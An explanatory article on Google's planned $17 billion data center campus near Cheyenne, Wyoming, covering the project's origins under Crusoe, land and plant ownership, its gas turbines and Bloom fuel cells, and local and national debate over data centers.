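# Google's First Data Center in Wyoming

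## What Google announced and how the project began

Google's first data center in Wyoming is a planned campus of four very large buildings on former ranch land about eight miles south of Cheyenne, the state capital. Google announced it on 5 November 2026 as a $17 billion investment. Planners in Laramie County, which includes Cheyenne, call it Project Tembo. The data center developer Crusoe and the pipeline company Tallgrass launched the project in July 2025, and under Crusoe it was called Project Jade. Google replaced Crusoe in June 2026.

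Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026) lists four partners. Tallgrass Energy owns gas pipelines and is building power plants next to the site. Black Hills Energy is a utility whose Wyoming electric subsidiary, Cheyenne Light, will sell Google its power. American Electric Power (AEP), a much larger utility, will build a 702-megawatt fuel cell plant, which will turn natural gas into electricity through an electrochemical reaction instead of burning it. Related Digital develops data centers. According to Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system*, the project with these partners "represents" the $17 billion. That wording leaves unclear how much of the sum Google itself will spend.

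Google's promises address common complaints about data centers. The company will pay for all the electricity the data center uses and for the new infrastructure its growth requires. Most of the carbon dioxide from the fuel cells will be stored permanently deep underground at a hub that Tallgrass runs in eastern Wyoming. Air cooling will spare the local water supply. Google's blog post, *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026), promised thousands of jobs. Google also expects to bring the county and its school district hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax, according to a Russian newspaper's account of that post, *Google вложит $17 млрд в дата-центр с энергетической инфраструктурой* (Век, 2026). The promises also include money for local education and worker training, but Google was still working out the specifics four days after the announcement,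 according to *Community perks for $17B Google data centers in Wyoming seen as ‘vague’* (Merzbach, 2026).

Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center* that Google gave neither the size of the campus nor a completion date. The available figures for both come from site plans, utility papers and the trade press, and they do not all agree.

### Data centers, megawatts and Cheyenne

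A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data center, most of the servers hold specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. These chips draw far more power per square foot than ordinary servers, and nearly all of that power becomes heat, so the industry usually measures a site's size by its electric power.

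A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Both measure power, the rate at which energy flows at a given moment. An average American home's draw averages a little over a kilowatt across the year, so one megawatt equals the draw of about 800 homes.

Megawatts measure both a customer's load, which is the power it draws, and a plant's capacity, which is the most power it can deliver, so the two are easy to confuse. AEP's fuel cells have a capacity of 702 MW, and they are only one of three power sources that Google named. The other two are gas-fired generation from Tallgrass and from Black Hills. MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026), a summary on a Montana business site, instead applies the fuel cells' figure to the whole project, describing it as a 702-megawatt data center.

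In 2025, Crusoe and Tallgrass announced a load of 1.8 GW. By the rule of thumb above, that is enough for about 1.4 million homes, in a state with fewer than 600,000 people. It is also about four times the highest total demand that Cheyenne Light, the local utility, has ever had to meet. That record was 439 MW in July 2026, according to measuredai, a newsletter on the physical infrastructure of AI that published a long primer on the project in August 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Meta's Cheyenne data center draws 152 MW, enough for the equivalent of 173,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That estimate leaves out cooling, so the two sites' figures are not directly comparable, but the new campus's load would still be around ten times as large.

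Cheyenne was courting data center operators long before the AI boom. Microsoft has been there since 2012. Matt Mead, then the governor, announced the company's first data center there, a $112 million project, citing plentiful cheap energy, a cool climate that lowers cooling costs, and more than one fiber-optic route, according to Mission Critical's *Microsoft to build large data center in Wyoming*. Wyoming's promoters still give the same reasons. Meta followed in 2024 with a 960-acre parcel in a business park, citing access to infrastructure and energy, according to Cheyenne LEADS's *Meta announces New Data Center, a Major Investment, in Cheyenne, Wyoming*. The area now has ten operating data centers, by MATR's count, and more are coming. In May 2026 Microsoft applied to the city for two more expansion areas, of 385 and about 35 acres, according to its *Cheyenne datacenter expansion update*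 (2026).

The site is meant to generate most of its own electricity from gas, so the pipeline matters more than the climate. Tallgrass's Rockies Express Pipeline, a 1,700-mile interstate line that starts in northwestern Colorado, crosses the southeastern corner of Wyoming near the site. Tallgrass needs only a 7.2-mile branch to reach the new plants.

### From Project Jade to Project Tembo

Crusoe and Tallgrass first announced the project publicly at the end of July 2025, as a 1.8 GW campus that could expand to 10 GW. Crusoe is a "neocloud", one of a group of young companies that build data centers and sell their computing power. AP's *Cheyenne to host massive AI data center* (2025) reported that the first stage would use more electricity than all the homes in Wyoming combined. Cheyenne's mayor, Patrick Collins, called it "a game changer". The developers did not name the customer.

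According to measuredai, the developers applied for a zone change in July 2025, and the county granted it in October without conditions. In December the Lazy D Grazing Association, a ranching business that had owned the land since 1965, deeded it to a Tallgrass subsidiary. On 6 January 2026 the county commissioners unanimously approved two site plans, one for the data center and one for the power plants beside it. Two days later AEP disclosed that it was buying about $2.65 billion worth of fuel cells for a plant near Cheyenne and that it had a 20-year deal to sell all of the plant's output. Reuters reported that AEP did not name the customer.

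That customer was Google, and by spring it was dealing with the county directly. The county's planning director told a hearing on 14 May that "we met with Google last week". Crusoe was still the developer, and the county's only confidentiality agreement was with Crusoe.

Crusoe's exit became public over three days in June. On 9 June Crusoe said it had "paused its development activities" at its customer's request. On 10 June Black Hills denied there was any pause. The utility said that Crusoe was no longer the development partner, that it was working directly with the customer itself, and that service was on track to begin in early 2028. On 11 June Bloomberg reported that Google had pushed Crusoe aside over costs and the timetable, and was trying to close a deal with the remaining partners.

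The events that measuredai compiled from public filings support Black Hills's denial that the project had stopped. Work on the data center buildings did halt, because the builder's stormwater permit, which covers runoff from earthworks, ended on 8 June and was not replaced. But construction of the substation that will connect the campus to the grid began on 10 June, the same day as the utility's denial, and Google filed its own site plan before the end of June. On 8 July the commissioners told residents that Crusoe had withdrawn, so "paused" described at most Crusoe's own position.

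Google's reason for wanting Crusoe out is harder to establish, because the explanation rests on Bloomberg's reporting. It is consistent with the project's schedule, which slipped by about a year while Crusoe was in charge. In February, Black Hills management was still giving the first quarter of 2027 as the date for first service, and by June the date was early 2028. This does not show who was at fault for the delay. In August, Linn Evans, the chief executive of Black Hills, played down the episode, telling investors that the utility had been negotiating with the end user from almost the first day and that Crusoe's departure had not affected the talks.

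Google's site plan, filed on 30 June, named Google as developer and owner through a wholly owned subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings LLC. According to measuredai's figures from a county memorandum, Google's plan reduced the built area by 23 percent, from 4.0 million square feet in Crusoe's plan to 3.08 million, and the number of data center buildings from five to four. The four data center buildings account for 2.84 million square feet, or about 710,000 each, and offices, logistics and network buildings take up the rest. *Google Revealed As Customer Behind 2.7GW Data Center Campus Near Cheyenne, Wyoming* (Oladimeji, 2026) also reports four data halls, on 716 acres.

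The 2.7 GW in that headline may describe the capacity of the power plants rather than the data center's load. Later coverage has repeated it as the size of the campus, but measuredai found the utility still describing a 1.8 GW data center in August. The air permit that the project received on 2 July covers turbines with a combined capacity of 2.76 GW under standard test conditions, which is close to the headline figure. The campus has also just lost a building, so it would not obviously need 50% more power, though it could, since newer chips pack more load into the same space. Век cautions against treating 2.7 GW as confirmed, and 1.8 GW remains the better-supported figure for the load. The 10 GW ceiling dates from the 2025 launch, but there is room to expand, since Tallgrass bought roughly another square mile of ranch land southeast of the park in July 2026.

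Google's public commitment grew over the following months. In early August it told Wyoming's utility regulator only that it was "considering" data center facilities in Cheyenne. In September it held an open house for residents. McCollum (2026), in *Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne*, described the site as lying among farmland, state land and a solar field, and a photograph with the story shows a county notice of proposed development on the fence. Google's large power contract with Black Hills also took effect in September, according to the *Google* page in Baxtel, a trade directory. On 14 October AEP announced its plan to invest about $4 billion in the 702 MW fuel-cell plant, with Google now named as the buyer of the plant's electricity under a 20-year power purchase agreement. Google made its own announcement three weeks later.

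### Who owns the land, the buildings and the plants

Google could replace Crusoe mid-project partly because Crusoe owned neither the land nor the power plants, and Google still does not own them. The site is the Switchgrass Industrial Park, 1,375 acres that Tallgrass holds through a subsidiary, Cheyenne Power Hub, LLC. Google's buildings will stand on about 716 of those acres. The other 659, immediately to the southwest, are Tallgrass's power-plant site, the Cheyenne Power Hub.

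The largest machines there will be two combined-cycle units, in which waste heat from a gas turbine drives a steam turbine. The two units together can deliver about 1.15 GW. Smaller gas turbines will meet the initial demand and later serve as backup. The solid oxide fuel cells, made by Bloom Energy of California, have a ceramic core and work at high temperature. They will occupy three yards totaling 86.8 acres, which AEP leases from Tallgrass.

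The table shows the ownership as traced by measuredai in August from deeds, site plans and federal filings. The figure for AEP's share of the fuel-cell company comes from Ehsan.

| Part of the project | Owner | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Tallgrass | Former Lazy D ranch; changed hands in December 2025 |
| Four data center buildings | Google, through Jupiter Star Holdings LLC | On Tallgrass's land |
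| Gas turbines | Tallgrass | Combined-cycle units plus smaller turbines |
| Fuel cells | Cheyenne Fuel Cell LLC, about 92% AEP | On land leased from Tallgrass |
| Gas pipeline and its new branch | Tallgrass | Rockies Express Pipeline |
| Substation on the power-plant site | Tallgrass | All the on-site plants connect here |
| Robinson Substation, the link to the grid | Black Hills | Google pays for it |

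Black Hills may add its own generators. It has been reserving equipment with money Google advanced, and Google listed gas-fired generation from Black Hills among the sources of power in its November announcement. In August, the utility was not yet ready to say how much capacity the generators would have.

Google will therefore own the part of the campus that uses electricity but none of the plants that generate it. Under the arrangement in a July filing with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the utility Black Hills buys the output of Tallgrass's turbines and the fuel cells and resells it to Google as a retail customer. The developers obscured the utility's role when their air permit application called the neighboring plant "behind-the-meter", a term for power that a customer takes directly from a plant on its own side of the utility's meter. The only large piece of electrical equipment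 on Google's side of the meter is a bank of batteries.

Related Digital, the data center arm of the real estate developer Related Companies, does not appear in this ownership record. It already has a project in Cheyenne, a $1.2 billion campus where it broke ground in October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wyoming Joins In on America’s AI Infrastructure Boom* (2025). That campus is on a separate 115-acre site, and its first building is for the cloud company CoreWeave. Related Digital's *Cheyenne* page gives its planned capacity as up to 420 MW. Reuters and Telecompaper both list Related Digital as a partner in the Google project but don't describe its role. Presumably Related will build or finance some of the data center, as it does for CoreWeave. If so, either the arrangement is newer than the June site plan, which listed Google as both developer and owner, or Related is working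 for Google as a contractor.

### Where construction stands

Google had not broken ground on its buildings when it announced the project. MATR, summarizing a report by the Wyoming news site WyoFile, said that groundbreaking would come soon and that Tallgrass was preparing a site of about one square mile for the first phase. Baxtel's timeline puts mass grading as early as late 2026, vertical construction in 2027 and the first building, DC-1A, in 2028.

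Work on the connections is further along. Tallgrass started on the pipeline branch in March 2026, and by July its crews were laying out pipe and finishing the concrete at the meter station. The Robinson Substation has been under construction since June. Those dates fit the early 2028 target for first service. AEP expects the fuel-cell plant to be in full service by December 2028, so the campus could start up before all its fuel cells are running.

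The completion date most often given for the whole campus is 2031. According to measuredai, that date comes from the county's planning director. Oladimeji also gave 2031 as the date in a July report. Google has not publicly committed to it.

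## The case for the project and the case against it

Google has yet to break ground, so both sides base their arguments on promises, permits and their experience of other data centers around Cheyenne. The governor, the mayor and the county commissioners support Google and its energy partners, and many union construction workers support the data center industry as a whole. The doubters are more scattered and include homeowners near the site, a conservation group and people who fear higher electricity bills. Many object more to the pace of data center building around Cheyenne than to this campus.

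### What Google and its partners argue

Google's case starts with its pledge to cover its own costs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Google pushes ahead with plans for $17 billion Wyoming data center*, quoted the pledge as "We'll cover infrastructure needs". It is meant to protect other customers, who can end up paying part of the cost when a utility builds power plants and lines for one huge customer.

Many data centers evaporate water for cooling, which is hard to defend in a dry state. Google has chosen air cooling instead to "minimize strain on local water resources", according to its announcement, quoted in *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026). At its open house in September, the company also promised to replenish the local watershed.

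Google also argues that the project will help a young technology grow. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust and injecting it deep underground permanently. Few power plants do it, largely because of the cost. A 20-year contract with a rich customer gives the builder a steady income to help cover that cost, and later builders can learn from this plant. Walter described the carbon capture as "innovative", and Udinmwen wrote that the project pushes carbon capture to 1 GW. The fuel-cell plant's capacity is 702 MW, so that figure presumably includes other projects.

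Tallgrass and Crusoe made a version of the carbon argument long before Google spoke publicly about the project. Their joint statement in July 2025 described Tallgrass's storage hub as close enough to "provide long-term carbon capture solutions" for the gas turbines, according to Smith (2026), who reported on the project for Inside Climate News. The two companies also mentioned future renewable energy, which the Wyoming Energy Authority, a state agency, took to include solar power in later stages. The campus will run on both turbines and fuel cells, but Google's promise in November was about the fuel cells.

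### Why state and local officials back it

Wyoming's economy depends largely on selling energy to other places. The state produces about 12 times as much energy as it consumes and exports almost three-fifths of its electricity, AP reported in 2025. A gas-powered data center gives the gas industry a large new customer inside the state. Governor Mark Gordon, a Republican, called the original plan "exciting news for Wyoming and for Wyoming natural gas producers".

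In August 2025 Gunnar Malm, who chaired the county commission, joined Senator Cynthia Lummis and Lee Zeldin, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, to meet the developers. Laramie County (2025) said afterwards that the project connected Wyoming's old gas industry with new data infrastructure and directly supported President Trump's AI Action Plan.

Gordon also wrote in a newspaper column, *Managing Data Centers to Protect Wyoming Way While Securing Our Economic Future* (Gordon, 2026), that data centers had been in Wyoming for more than 20 years, quietly providing stable, well-paid jobs and making the economy less dependent on a few industries. He wrote that new partners have to "ride for the brand", a cowboy phrase for loyalty to one's employer.

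Patrick Collins, the mayor of Cheyenne, argues that the city has learned how to set terms. He told the Legislature's Select Water Committee on 7 May 2026 that data center companies must buy power under the utility's tariff for very large customers and "will pay for every aspect of their electrical services", according to Cowboy State Daily's *As Data Centers Boom, Wyomingites Want To Know* (2026). His office also insists on closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. Google's site is outside the city limits, so the mayor cannot simply impose these terms there, but Google has the same kind of large-power contract with Black Hills.

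Some of the support for the industry has come from the people who build data centers. Matthew Miles, a union pipefitter, told the city council in May that he and other workers from Casper, Cheyenne, Laramie and elsewhere had been working in other states, away from their families, "until Meta ramped up and brought all of us home". Meta's data center is a different project, but Google's campus would need the same trades for years.

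### "Data Centers the Wyoming Way"

Gordon signed Executive Order 2026-03, titled "Data Centers the Wyoming Way", on 3 June 2026. By then, residents' worries had led Cheyenne to consider a moratorium on new data centers. WyoFile, a nonprofit news site, has the fullest account of the five-page order. The order took effect immediately and directs state agencies to work together so that the data center boom does not raise existing customers' rates, harm communities, degrade natural resources or threaten water supplies. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Gordon Orders 'Responsible' Data Center Development In Wyoming* (2026), it also covers "other large-load facilities", meaning other very large users of electricity.

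The order sets out a list of principles called the "Wyoming Data Center Development Framework". It encourages technology and practices that minimize water use and protect water quality. It also encourages open, continual communication about proposed projects, with meaningful opportunities for the public to take part. Developers should "demonstrate a commitment" to the places where they operate through local partnerships, charitable gifts, investment in workers and housing, and good corporate conduct. The governor's news release, which SVI-NEWS printed as *Governor Gordon Signs Executive Order "Data Centers the Wyoming Way"*, adds wildlife conservation to these principles.

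Most of this is encouragement. The firm instructions are for state agencies, which had 60 days to recommend how to put the principles into practice, and WyoFile's account mentions no penalty for a developer that ignores them. Supporters see the order as confirming what already works. Collins told WyoFile that it reflected much of what Cheyenne was doing, and Cheyenne LEADS (2026), the local economic development organization, welcomed it as clear guidance for investors. Heather Madrid criticized the governor's stance in an August guest column, *Sorry, governor. Opposing data centers doesn’t make us sheep* (Madrid, 2026). She argued that industries often make extravagant promises to Wyoming and that the state keeps having to learn the same hard lesson.

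Google's November promises on power costs, water and worker training closely match the order. Google may have written them with the order in mind, or the promises and the order may both be responses to the same complaints.

### Objections from neighbors, conservationists and customers

People in Cheyenne were asking about water, energy and air pollution well before Google's name came up. Wyoming Public Media's *How one data center being built in Cheyenne sees their role* (2025) reported those questions when Related Digital broke ground on a campus there. The size of the Crusoe and Tallgrass project made them more pressing. When the county approved that project in January 2026, *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts* (Jean, 2026) reported that it could use nearly three times as much power as the entire state, although that comparison depends on the disputed 2.7 GW figure.

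The best-documented objections to this site come from its neighbors and concern deep wells. Randy Fox, president of the Hyndman Homesites Homeowners Association, and another resident, Thomas White, spoke at the county's hearings. They feared that drilling could damage drinking water connected to the Ogallala Aquifer, the large body of groundwater under the Great Plains. Construction Owners, a trade site, quoted Fox as saying, "You don't know until you punch a hole in it." White asked what would happen if a well leaked into the aquifer, and how much water the project would take out. Their argument is strong even if a leak is unlikely, because contaminated groundwater is very hard to clean. A household that depends on a well has reason to want proof that drilling is safe before it starts. In a letter, the homeowners also objected to turbine emissions and wastewater ponds, according to Gizmodo's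 *Wyoming Just Greenlit America’s Largest Data Center Project*. The commissioners approved both site plans unanimously.

An episode at Meta's data center has since lent some support to such fears. In March 2026 Cheyenne's water utility withdrew a Meta contractor's permission to discharge industrial wastewater after finding a rare bacterium in the wastewater system. The cleanup took months and put the city's reuse water system out of service. Residents heard about the contamination only at the end of June and learned of Meta's part in it in July, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office in *Hageman Demands Answers from Meta Over Data Center Water Contamination* (2026). Google was not involved, but residents who learned of the contamination three months late have less reason to trust assurances from the city or any company.

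Conservationists have mostly asked the state to slow down. Auna Kaufmann of the Wyoming Outdoor Council told a committee hearing that the rush was moving faster than many small towns could handle, SVI-NEWS reported. She accepted that the developers now arriving were acting in good faith, but worried that nobody knew how much water the industry would need, especially for all the new power plants that would serve it. At a campus with its own gas plants, the plants' water use remains an open question even with air-cooled servers.

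A broader climate objection is that a new gas plant can run for decades and, without carbon capture, emits carbon dioxide the whole time. Experts told AP in 2025 that companies could reduce the climate effect of data centers by powering them with renewable energy. The Daily Climate's *AI data center planned in Wyoming will consume more electricity* described gas as reliable but high in carbon emissions, and noted that renewables need new transmission lines and storage. Critics who favor renewables would see carbon capture as a remedy for a problem that Google could have avoided.

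Fear of higher bills is the most widespread objection. AP reported that customers might pay more as utilities plan for huge data center projects on the grid, a concern Google's pledge directly addresses. The Daily Climate noted that very large new demand could also tighten energy supplies and raise prices in the wider market. That could happen even if Google paid its own bill in full. WyoFile columnist Kerry Drake wrote in *Data centers may be far from the savior* (Drake, 2026) that cities, counties and the state must address public concern about both electricity and water.

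Complaints from people near Tallgrass's carbon dioxide facilities are much harder to assess. An anonymous commenter on measuredai's primer, who claimed to run a ranch across from the pump station, said the station had not gone through any permitting and had no state or federal oversight. Nobody has confirmed that account. Earlier in the same exchange, the newsletter's writer had counted six air-quality actions by state environmental regulators on the hub since June 2024, which suggests there was at least some oversight. The writer's only reply to the complaint was that public filings could not confirm what the commenter had heard from workers.

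### Hearings and votes around Cheyenne

Besides holding the open house, Google spoke with more than 200 local residents about their concerns, according to MATR's summary of WyoFile's reporting. By then, local people had been arguing for months, mostly about other companies' projects.

In April 2026, residents were signing petitions, and one city councilman said development had "completely outstripped the ability of the county and the city to plan", as Meadows (2026) reported in *Opposition To Cheyenne Data Centers Grows As City Moves To Add Them*. Another council member, Larry Wolfe, said more than 70 data centers were at some stage of discussion.

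On 18 May a council committee spent four hours hearing views on a 12-month data center moratorium. Union workers described life-changing jobs, and people living near data centers talked about water and noise, according to Jean (2026), in *Cheyenne City Committee Won’t Support — Or Reject — Data Center Moratorium*. The committee made no recommendation, and the full council then voted the moratorium down 8-1. The moratorium probably would not have stopped Google, because the county had approved the campus on land outside the city.

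Opposition continued after the vote. On 28 September the council voted 8-2 to annex Cox Ranch, 1,260 acres intended for another data center, a decision it had postponed since April. Critics told council members that many people "have totally, completely given up on you", according to Jackson (2026), in *Data Center Critics Angry As Cheyenne Council OKs Another Data Center Annexation*. Opponents of a Microsoft project then tried to force a public vote on a separate annexation. They needed signatures from 2,700 Cheyenne voters but fell about 900 short, Davis (2026) reported in *Petition challenging Cheyenne’s Microsoft data center fails*.

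In August, many candidates around Cheyenne who had campaigned on tough positions against the data center boom lost to more moderate ones, according to Bleizeffer (2026), in *How did data center skepticism impact elections in southeastern Wyoming?*. This suggests that the angriest people at the hearings do not speak for most local voters. The results do not show that those voters are enthusiastic about data centers, since moderates can also want strict conditions.

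### The November midterms

Voters elsewhere in the country opposed data centers much more strongly. On 3 November 2026, two days before Google's announcement, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers. Reuters, citing the election site Ballotpedia, reported that all but one went against the industry.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, four of its towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centers. At 1.8 GW, Google's Wyoming campus would be about 70 times the 25 MW limit. All seven measures in Illinois also went against data centers. People in Cheyenne would recognize the voters' reasons, which were electricity bills, water, noise, land use and, as Betz (2026) noted in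 *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, a wish for local control.

Data centers' 40 defeats in 41 ballot measures overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But the opposition extends beyond those towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Candidates critical of data centers also won statewide races. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end the industry's sales tax exemption, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

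Shares in Bloom Energy, the fuel-cell maker, fell more than 14 percent as investors worried about possible restrictions, according to Reuters. Wyoming, where Trump won more than 70 percent of the vote in 2024, may look safer for Google than Texas now does. But Republican leadership offers limited protection, since both Hageman, who demanded answers from Meta, and the governor who asked developers to act responsibly are Republicans.

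The campus already has its zoning and air permit, so opponents must now focus on the remaining decisions, including a lease of state land. Google and Tallgrass say they need exclusive access to 1,700 acres, an area larger than the entire Switchgrass Industrial Park. The lease would close that land to the public, potentially for 70 years, according to *Wyoming state land would be closed to public* (Bleizeffer, 2026). The state's top elected officials considered the request on 3 December but postponed a decision (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease*).

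### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much change a county should accept, and how fast. The rest comes down to four questions that evidence can help answer:

1. How much of the site's carbon dioxide will Google's partners capture? Google promises to store most of what the fuel cells emit, but the gas turbines will emit it too.
2. Does Google's pledge to pay its own way protect the utility's other customers? Google and the mayor say that it does. The doubters fear costs that never appear on Google's bill.
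3. What will happen to the water and air near the site? Google's answer on water is air cooling, while the neighbors ask about wells, wastewater and turbine exhaust.
4. How much will the county gain in jobs and taxes? Google's estimates are large, but critics such as Madrid have heard large promises from industry before.

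## Where the electricity will come from

The answers to all four questions depend on which power plants serve the campus and how much each one runs. AEP's fuel cells, Tallgrass's turbines and Black Hills' own new plants will use natural gas. Black Hills and AEP both announced long-term contracts with Google in October 2026. Their figures probably overlap, which explains some of the confusion about the project's size.

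### How a solid oxide fuel cell works

A fuel cell works like a battery that runs for as long as it has fuel. Each of Bloom Energy's cells is a thin ceramic plate that operates at roughly 800°C, with air on one side and fuel on the other. Steam first turns the methane in natural gas into hydrogen and carbon monoxide. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes negatively charged ions. These ions pass through the hot ceramic to the fuel side, where they combine with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide to form water and carbon dioxide, and release their extra electrons. The ceramic blocks electrons, so they can return to the air side only through a wire, where they flow as electric current.

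The overall reaction is the same as in a gas flame, CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O. Each molecule of methane sends eight electrons around the circuit. The fuel cell converts the fuel's chemical energy directly into electricity, whereas a gas turbine converts it first into heat, then motion, then electricity, and loses energy along the way. The fuel cell still produces carbon dioxide, but in a more concentrated stream than a turbine's exhaust, which makes it easier to capture.

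One cell produces less than a volt, so Bloom stacks many of them and packs the stacks into cabinets of a few hundred kilowatts each. A 702 MW plant needs roughly two thousand cabinets. Inverters convert the cells' direct current to the alternating current that the data center's electrical system uses.

### AEP's contracts for the fuel cells

AEP's interest in fuel cells predates the Wyoming project. In November 2024, it announced an agreement with Bloom for up to 1 GW of fuel cells, meant for data centers and other large customers that could not wait for the grid to expand (AEP, 2024). The first firm order was for 100 MW, according to EnergyTech's *AEP Orders up to 1 GW in Fuel Cells*. The full gigawatt would have nearly doubled Bloom's installed capacity worldwide, and Utility Dive reported at the time that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies doubted AEP would ever buy that much.

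AEP took up most of the remaining 900 MW on 4 January 2026, when it agreed to pay the $2.65 billion. Benzinga's *AEP Subsidiary Signs $2.65B Deal For Solid Oxide Fuel Cells* (2026) reproduces the filing, which describes the purchase as "unconditional". The customer's agreement to buy the electricity was conditional, and the two sides expected to meet the conditions by the second quarter. If they failed, AEP would recover all the capital and costs it had put in, as Reuters reporter Dharna Bafna noted. AEP therefore risked little of its own money by committing to Bloom before its customer had fully committed.

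Crusoe left in the second quarter. The parties extended the deadline in June, according to measuredai, and kept a decision point in December 2026. AEP's finance chief said the company could sell the cells back to the customer at cost plus about 10 percent if the deal failed. Google could also send them to another site, which "could be anywhere in the U.S."

AEP owns 92 percent of Cheyenne Fuel Cell LLC, and funds advised by the investment firm Basalt Infrastructure Partners own the other 8 percent. AEP plans to start construction in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Google заключила 20-летний договор на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom* (2026), a Russian trade report on the October contract with Google. AEP has publicly tied the plant to both Google and Cheyenne, so a move elsewhere looks unlikely. The December decision point still applies unless the October contract replaced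 it.

Figures for the plant's size also vary. Tallgrass described about 650 MW of fuel cells in its July filing with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the site's air permit allows up to 900 MW. The 702 MW in AEP's announcement may reflect a larger order, or it may be the cells' rating before subtracting the power the plant's own equipment uses.

### Tallgrass's turbines

The two combined-cycle units are Mitsubishi M501JACs, among the largest gas turbines made for the American grid. At sea level, the pair would deliver 1.33 GW. Cheyenne is at about 6,200 feet, where the air is thinner, so each turbine has less oxygen for combustion and less mass flowing through it. measuredai calculates from the permit that the site's conditions cut output by 12.7 percent, to 580 MW per unit.

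The permit of 2 July covers 40 smaller turbines besides these two. Most are derived from jet engines, and some arrive on trailers. They run in "simple cycle", without a steam turbine to recover the waste heat, so they use more gas per unit of electricity but start quickly. Twenty-four are temporary and will power the first data center buildings and help start the combined-cycle plant. The other 16 are permanent and will supplement the large units or replace them during outages.

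Tallgrass asked to change this fleet less than three weeks after getting the permit. Its amendment of 21 July would keep the two M501JACs and replace the other 40 turbines with 30 Baker Hughes NovaLT16s and 24 Mitsubishi FT8s. The number of turbines would rise from 42 to 56, but their combined capacity at Cheyenne's altitude would fall from 2.20 GW to 1.83 GW. State regulators had not ruled on the amendment when measuredai published its primer in August.

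measuredai connects the reduction to Google's smaller campus, but the campus's expected load stayed at 1.8 GW. Tallgrass may instead have picked the machines that it could get soonest, or already have known that Black Hills would supply part of the capacity. Tallgrass itself told FERC in July that the configuration was "not yet final and may change".

### Why buy fuel cells at all?

Fuel cells have little or no efficiency advantage over the large turbines. A new Bloom cell converts up to about 65 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, falling toward the low 50s as the cell ages. The M501JAC, with its steam turbine, is rated at about 64 percent at full output. Both figures follow the manufacturers' convention of ignoring the heat carried off by water vapor in the exhaust. Fuel cells are clearly more efficient than simple-cycle turbines, which convert about 35 to 40 percent.

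Fuel cells also cost more than combined-cycle gas plants. AEP's $4 billion for 702 MW of fuel cells works out at about $5,700 per kilowatt, while new combined-cycle plants in the United States have recently cost very roughly $2,000 to $3,000. Tallgrass's own plant is harder to compare because it is unclear how much capacity the company's investment of more than $7 billion covers. If it covers the whole 2.2 GW fleet in the July permit, the cost is about $3,200 per kilowatt. If it covers only the two large units, the cost is over $6,000, more than the fuel cells. The lower figure is probably closer, because $7 billion is far too much for two turbines, even at today's prices. Fuel cells need new stacks every few years, so their purchase price is only part of their cost over a 20-year contract.

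Speed is Bloom's main selling point. Its chief executive, KR Sridhar, told investors in October that Bloom had delivered power to a Utah site for the software company Oracle in under two months, according to 董's *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！*, a Chinese report on Bloom's third-quarter results. He also cited an estimate by Nvidia's head that each quarter of delay costs the owner of a 1 GW data center $10 billion in revenue. If the true figure is even half that, getting AEP's fuel cells one quarter sooner than turbines would justify paying around $2 billion more for them. But both men sell equipment to customers in a hurry, so the estimate deserves some suspicion.

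The Cheyenne plant will take much longer, almost three years from the January 2026 order to full operation. That is about as long as a combined-cycle plant takes to build once its turbines are on hand. The July permit covers the Cheyenne fuel cells, despite Sridhar's claim that Bloom's systems need no air pollution permit. Still, AEP can bring the plant's two thousand cabinets into service in stages, whereas each combined-cycle unit must come into service nearly all at once.

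Turbines can take years to get, and fuel cells may have helped more with that delay. *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google* (Patel, 2026) reports that AEP has reserved about 13 GW of gas turbines for use through 2031. In October, AEP also agreed to buy up to 1.6 GW of linear generators, another kind of gas-fueled machine, over eight years, according to *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW* (Howland, 2026). AEP is buying several kinds of generator at once because demand is growing faster than any one supplier can deliver, and it evidently does not regard fuel cells as a replacement for turbines.

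### Black Hills' plants and the link to the grid

Black Hills will invest $1.8 billion in new gas-fired generation for Google, according to Pattanaik (2026). In a 2024 briefing for Wyoming legislators, Black Hills Energy (2024) had already listed generators "built specifically for the customer" among the ways to serve a large data center. Preparations for this project began in April 2026, when the utility and its customer agreed to reserve equipment with long delivery times. By 10 June the customer had advanced more than $200 million toward it, according to Black Hills Corp. (2026).

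The utility will also provide up to 590 MW of grid service and manage about 2.1 GW of contracted resources through a private microgrid, according to Williams (2026), in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*. A microgrid is a small network that can balance its own supply and demand. In the design Tallgrass filed in July, the turbines and fuel cells feed a substation on Tallgrass's land, and about twenty lines, each a mile and a half long, carry the power to the data center. Two half-mile lines connect the same substation to Black Hills' Robinson Substation and the wider grid. The design caps the flow from the plants to the grid at 600 MW. Grid power for Google presumably comes in over the same two lines, which would explain why the amount of grid service is close to that cap.

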